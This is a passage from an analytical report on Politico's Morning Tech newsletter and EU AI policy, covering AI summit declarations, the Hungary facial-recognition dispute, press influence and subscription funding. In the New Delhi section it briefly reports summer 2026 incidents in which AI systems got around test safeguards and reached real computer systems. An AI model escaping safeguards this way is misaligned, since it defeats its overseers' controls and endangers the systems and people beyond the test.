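The United States and Britain objected to the declaration for almost opposite reasons. Washington disagreed with its direction. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned European governments against tightening the rules on American companies. Britain objected to how little the declaration contained. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of it, but that it wasn't clear enough in practice about global governance and didn't deal properly with the harder questions about national security.

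The British explanation is consistent with what Britain had signed before, though many people read it as cover for siding with Washington. Part of the Seoul statement was about severe risks, which the Paris text mostly left out. Britain and the United States had also both changed government since Seoul, so neither refusal necessarily means that the same people had changed their minds.

For readers in Brussels, the American refusal to sign mattered more than the declaration, which created no duties. Vance's speech was an early sign of the pressure that returned in November, when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Morning Tech's coverage before the summit is behind a paywall, and no other outlet seems to have credited it with a story on who would sign.

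### New Delhi and the Call for Control

The next summit was in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain joined the final declaration, along with China and dozens of other countries. The declaration was again voluntary and general, which is probably why governments that agree on little were willing to join it.

Seven months later, on 21 September 2026, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a more specific, one-page statement led by Norway and Finland. Its reasons for acting include incidents that summer in which AI systems got around test safeguards and into real computer systems. The signatories ask companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a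 new international institution that could set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The first of these requests adds little in Europe, where signatories of the code have already agreed to test their most advanced models and involve outside evaluators. The new institution is a much bigger step and goes far beyond anything in the Paris declaration.

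Sources differ on how many countries have signed. The Finnish list has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, also give 20 governments and the EU. A day after the Finnish publication, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Politico's report, as Uuk summarises it, listed Finland, Norway and 20 others. The statement is open to new signatures, so the counts could all be correct for different days.

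"The EU" also overstates who signed. Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, but only eight of the 27 member states were on the first list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. France was not on it, and neither were the other three countries that had hosted an AI summit. The United States, China and Japan were also missing, so most of the governments asking for control of the most powerful models were from countries where companies don't build them.

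Pollet and Haeck covered the American side of this for Politico Pro. According to Uuk's summary, Virkkunen told a conference that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security even though Washington opposes international regulation, and that talks were under way in the G7 and elsewhere. President Donald Trump had just called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". The Call, which was free to read in full on a government website, looks to the UN for a new institution. A government affairs team that learned about the G7 talks from the Pro story could turn its attention to them.

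Britain's coming presidency of the G20 may be another route to a global AI agreement. In the week the Call came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain wanted to broker one during its presidency, according to Stanciuc, although Britain hadn't signed the Call.

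## How subscriber-only stories spread, and what influence they have

Morning Tech's story about the 62 lawmakers and Hungary's facial recognition plan is probably the easiest of its exclusives to follow without a subscription. The Commission had a clear choice about whether to take legal action against Hungary, and letters and campaigners' reports show much of what it did over the next year.

### An exclusive about Hungary

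In the name of protecting children, Hungary's parliament passed a law on 18 March 2025 banning public events that portray homosexuality or a change of sex. The law also lets the authorities use facial image analysis to fine people who take part, according to *Hungary's Pride ban* (De Groot, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service.

The AI Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places. It makes exceptions for cases such as terrorism and other serious crimes, but not for joining a banned march. The Act is more lenient about footage that police analyse later. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that a Commission spokesperson told Euronews the plan's legality would depend on whether the Hungarian police used facial recognition live or on recorded footage.

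Others had raised the AI Act problem weeks before Morning Tech's story. Heise online's *Pride parades* reports that just after the vote, Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act for Brando Benifei, told Euractiv that the Act no longer allowed police to use facial recognition this way. On 26 March Benifei called the plan illegal in an interview with Kroet and said Hungary would be the "first big test" of the Act. The ambassadors of 22 countries protested the next day, and Parliament debated the plan with Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, on 2 April. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published a joint demand for action, *Civil society to European Commission* (2025), on 17 April. Politico's free article on the plan appeared later that month.

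Morning Tech's exclusive followed, and Haeck announced it on Bluesky around 30 April, judging by the surrounding posts. The dispute was already public, but the exclusive added that 62 MEPs backed the complaint. This was useful because it showed support beyond Benifei, though 62 is less than a tenth of Parliament's 720 members.

Politico's source isn't known. The signatories had the most obvious motive, since people who collect signatures usually want publicity, and Morning Tech reaches the officials and lobbyists they would want to impress. But their assistants, or colleagues they had asked to sign, could also have passed the questions on. The Commission had less to gain from a story about pressure on itself.

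Pro subscribers, who include people inside the EU institutions, could read the full story first, so an official who had to deal with Hungary could have learned about the questions from Morning Tech. Haeck's post then made public the number of signatories, the subject and the addressee, and linked to Pro for the rest. Details such as the wording of the questions presumably stayed behind the paywall. These are most useful to someone who wants to contact the signatories or prepare an answer.

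Politico's free article is easier to trace than Morning Tech's exclusive about the 62 lawmakers, which no other outlet seems to have credited to the newsletter. Skai Kritis, a regional news site in Crete, retold the free article in Greek and credited Politico. Haeck had posted that the EU was "looking into" whether the plan was illegal, but the Greek site described this as a formal assessment.

### What the Commission did

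The Commission normally has six weeks to answer a written question from a member of Parliament. Its reply to the 62 lawmakers doesn't seem to have attracted any coverage. The best record of its position that summer is a letter to a different recipient.

On 15 July the Dutch government wrote to the Commission about the Hungarian laws and complained, among other things, that they allowed facial recognition. The Commission replied on 12 August that it was "closely analysing" the changes, had asked Hungary to clarify several provisions and would not hesitate to act where appropriate. The reply contained nothing specific about facial recognition or the AI Act. In June, De Groot had said the Commission condemned the law for violating the AI Act and the right to peaceful assembly. If that description was accurate, the Commission was more guarded in its reply to the Dutch government.

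Budapest Pride had already taken place by August. In *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, published on 30 September 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and two other groups were still asking for an infringement procedure, in which the Commission formally tells a government to comply with EU law and can then take it to court. They wanted protection for people going to another Pride march, in Pécs. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, written a year after its campaign began, says observers saw facial recognition vans at both marches and that the technology "remains unchallenged" in Hungary.

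That is weak evidence that the exclusive had influence, though a year is a short time in this kind of dispute. The Commission took Hungary to court in July 2022 over an earlier law restricting LGBT content, and in August 2025 it was still waiting for a judgment. An official could have taken the 62 signatures seriously and still have produced no visible result by the following spring.

In October 2026, Hungarian lawmakers voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from a law passed under Viktor Orbán (Euronews, *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law*, 2026). It isn't clear whether they also changed the rules on facial recognition. The vote was much more likely a result of Hungarian politics than of a newsletter item from 18 months earlier.

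### How other newsletters pass the stories on

People who don't subscribe to Pro can learn about many of its stories from newsletters that summarise the press. One is the EU AI Act Newsletter, published every two weeks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. techUK, which represents technology companies in Britain, also publishes dispatches from Brussels.

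Issue 101 of the Future of Life Institute newsletter and the techUK dispatch of 30 April 2026 give a rough idea of how much each publication relies on Politico. Both appeared shortly after the AI Act trilogue broke down. Three of the newsletter's eight headed items name Politico as a source, as does one of the dispatch's six. One of the 14 items names Euractiv, and none names Morning Tech. Two issues from the same busy period can't establish a trend, but the Institute's issue 112, from that autumn, also summarised at least two Pro stories.

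The newsletter relied on Politico more heavily for news than the total suggests. Three of its four items on the legislative process came from Politico, and Haeck wrote or co-wrote all three. The analysis came from elsewhere, including Tech Policy Press and Times Higher Education. So readers who used the free summary for news from inside the institutions depended largely on one Politico reporter, plus Maximilian Henning at Euractiv.

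A free summary can come too late to act on. Haeck reported, based on a draft agenda, that Parliament's internal market committee had invited Anthropic to a hearing that Wednesday about Mythos, a model the company had held back because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The draft also listed Virkkunen and the head of the AI Office. Someone who saw the story immediately could suggest questions to a committee member, while someone who relied on a newsletter published every two weeks might have only a day or two to do so, or might learn of the hearing too late.

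techUK credited Politico for remarks by a senior Commission official, Philippe Van Damme, who had said that European "sovereign" cloud services turned out about 10 percent cheaper in tenders. Its item on the trilogue named no news outlet, although it included the length of the talks and a possible date in mid-May for the next round. techUK may have had those details from its own contacts or members. It may also have read them in the press and not said so, as professional readers often do, which means that a count of citations probably misses some of Politico's influence.

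Parliament's researchers also use Politico. De Groot's briefing on Hungary mentions a letter from the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner and apparently links to a copy on Politico's website, in a file labelled "Brussels Playbook". This is good evidence that Politico is a convenient place to find documents, but it concerns the free newsletter rather than subscriber-only coverage. The same briefing links to Euractiv for the Commission's reaction to the Hungarian law.

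### What kind of influence

There is reasonably good evidence that people in the EU institutions read Politico. A 2018 survey by the polling firm ComRes and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller ranked Politico Europe first among media covering the EU. The survey predates the AI Act, and because it covered Politico as a whole, it can't show how many people read Morning Tech or what they did after reading it. No later survey seems to measure Morning Tech separately.

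The Council's purchases are better evidence in one respect, because they show what an institution spent money on. The Council has invoices for Politico subscriptions from 2016 to 2024, and it probably wouldn't keep renewing something that nobody used. But its staff might want Pro for the legislative database or energy coverage and never open Morning Tech.

It is harder to show that Morning Tech sets the agenda, meaning that officials or other journalists take up a subject because the newsletter raised it. In the Hungarian case, Euractiv, Euronews, campaigners and Parliament itself had all raised the subject before Morning Tech did. The evidence is stronger for Politico as a whole. When three of the four news items in a specialist newsletter come from Politico's reporting, Politico has some influence over what that newsletter's readers think is happening in Brussels. But the breakdown of the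 trilogue would have been the main AI story that week whoever covered it.

The evidence that Morning Tech has changed a decision is weakest of all. If the Commission had opened a case over facial recognition in May 2025, it would have been very hard to credit the newsletter, because more than 40 organisations had signed an open letter coordinated by ECNL, and 20 member states called on the Commission on 27 May to use its rule-of-law powers if Hungary didn't back down. In mid-June the German public broadcaster DW reported that a cross-party group of lawmakers was heading to Budapest. A newsletter item might have helped by showing officials that the issue would persist, but it would have been a small part of the pressure.

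The strongest case for Morning Tech's influence is the more modest claim that it can change what people do that day. For example, a lobbyist might call a different office, or a spokesperson might prepare an answer before the midday press briefing. This seems very likely, given who subscribes, and it could occasionally affect the wording of a clause. But it mostly happens in private, and the people involved have little reason to credit a newsletter.

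### The competition

Politico's competitors make it even harder to isolate the effect of a Morning Tech story, because several of them talk to the same people. Their coverage of AI policy suggests some differences:

| Publication | Where it seems strongest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MLex | Legal consequences for companies | What signing the code of practice could mean for scrutiny and fines |
| Euractiv | Early documents and interviews | The AI Office's first information requests, August 2026 |
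| Agence Europe | Negotiating texts and details of deals | Parliament's draft compromise on the AI Act, March 2026 |
| Table.Media | German politics and industry | The dispute over industrial AI, April 2026 |

Contexte, the French news service that once employed Laura Kayali, sells to a similar professional audience. Its influence on AI policy is harder to judge, because other publications seem to cite it less in English.

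Agence Europe differs from Morning Tech mainly in format. Its *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 13640* (2025) lists the day's news under headings such as the Court of Justice and external action, with Montenegro's hopes of joining the EU a few lines below a court ruling on the Commission president's text messages. Anyone can read the list of headlines. The bulletin suits readers who want a record of everything the EU did that day, while Morning Tech is better for people who already follow technology policy and want to know what has changed since yesterday.

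MLex is probably the better purchase for somebody who only has to comply with the AI Act. Politico is more useful to people who want to know which lawmaker or government is about to act. The story about the 62 lawmakers is a good example, even though Euractiv reported the legal argument weeks earlier.

### Unequal access and interested sources

An obvious objection to Morning Tech is that it gives useful information about public decisions only to those who can pay. Politico Pro was expensive for a small charity even at its 2018 starting price, and its customers tend to be organisations that already have people in Brussels.

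Campaigners have a related complaint about the EU institutions. In spring 2026, 35 organisations and researchers wrote to the AI Office about the Advisory Forum, which they described as the only formal way for civil society to be heard on how the AI Act is applied. Applications had closed the previous September, but seven months later the forum still didn't exist. They said officials were meanwhile discussing banned uses and high-risk systems largely with groups based in Brussels. The Commission had tested its plan to amend the Act in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

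Politico's reporters can fairly say that they narrow this gap as well as profit from it. Without them, only the few lobbyists whom an official had chosen to tell might know what a draft contains. Some of their stories become free, and their posts often reveal the main point. This defends the reporting better than the delay, because the days before a story becomes free are often when a reader can still do something about it. The institutions could solve much of the problem by publishing their drafts and setting up the forum.

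Leaks are also a problem because sources choose what to leak and when. In late April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the American government had written to the Commission about the code of practice. The Commission confirmed receiving a letter, and Politico then obtained the full text and offered it to subscribers. In the letter, the administration urged the Commission to "pause" the AI Act and attacked the code. An American official might have leaked it to show companies that Washington was fighting for them, or a European official who disliked the pressure might have leaked it to embarrass the Commission into standing firm.

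Readers couldn't tell which from the letter itself, but they could judge its contents, and it is harder for a source to mislead people with a full document than with a description of one. The risk is greater with drafts, because officials can leak an extreme version to make the final proposal look moderate. The leaked Digital Omnibus drafts misled readers about the delay, whatever the motive for leaking them.

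### Sponsors and public money

Companies that Politico's reporters cover can sponsor its events and pages. The worry is that a sponsor might get gentler treatment, or more contact with policymakers than its critics can afford. Politico's AI & Tech Summit produces news as well as income. At the 2025 summit, Eva Maydell, a lawmaker who works on technology policy, attacked the EU's plans for technological independence, and Haeck promoted both her remarks and the event in one post.

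Sponsorship doesn't have to affect the reporting. That same spring, Haeck published an analysis that an industry sponsor would have disliked. It covered how the Commission had stopped defending its technology laws and started talking about the burden on companies, which Haeck described as a narrative pushed by Big Tech lobby groups. One article can't rule out less visible effects, such as a story that nobody pursued, which outsiders can almost never detect. The contact with policymakers is a more straightforward concern, since it is part of what makes a conference worth sponsoring.

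EU institutions also subscribe to Politico, and a journalist tried to find out how much the Council of the European Union pays. On 27 June 2025 the journalist asked the Council for all its documents about Politico subscriptions. On 11 August the Council released partial copies of 11 invoices and 11 purchase orders from 2016 to 2024. It withheld the prices as commercially sensitive, saying that publishing them could distort competition in current and future tenders, and found no overriding public interest in releasing them. The Council's *Public access to documents* (2025) contains the request, the reply and the journalist's appeal.

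The journalist appealed a week later, arguing that the Council had applied the exception too broadly. Two EU advisory bodies, the European Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions, had already disclosed what they paid for Pro. The journalist wanted at least enough information to work out the Council's total for each year.

The larger argument in the appeal was that subscriptions can act as a form of subsidy. A publication that depends on EU institutions for income might be afraid to lose it, and could treat them more gently. The journalist quoted the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law on editorial independence, on the risk that governments can use opaque spending to "covertly subsidise" media. The appeal also named Politico's competitors Euractiv, Agence Europe and MLex as publications that might be vulnerable in the same way.

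The Council's papers show that it bought the subscription through a public tender. Pro appears on line 1910 of a spreadsheet of resources, which suggests a bulk purchase of many publications and databases. That looks more like a library order than a favour. Politico also has many other Pro customers, so losing one institution probably wouldn't threaten it. Losing all the EU institutions at once could be more serious, but nobody can estimate the effect without knowing the prices.

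The Council's case for secrecy is strongest for recent contracts. If the Council buys one product from one supplier, even a yearly total comes close to revealing the price. An invoice from 2016 seems much less likely to help a competitor nearly a decade later. Releasing the older figures would have let the public judge whether the sums were large enough to matter, with little commercial harm to the Council or Politico. It isn't clear how the Council decided the appeal.
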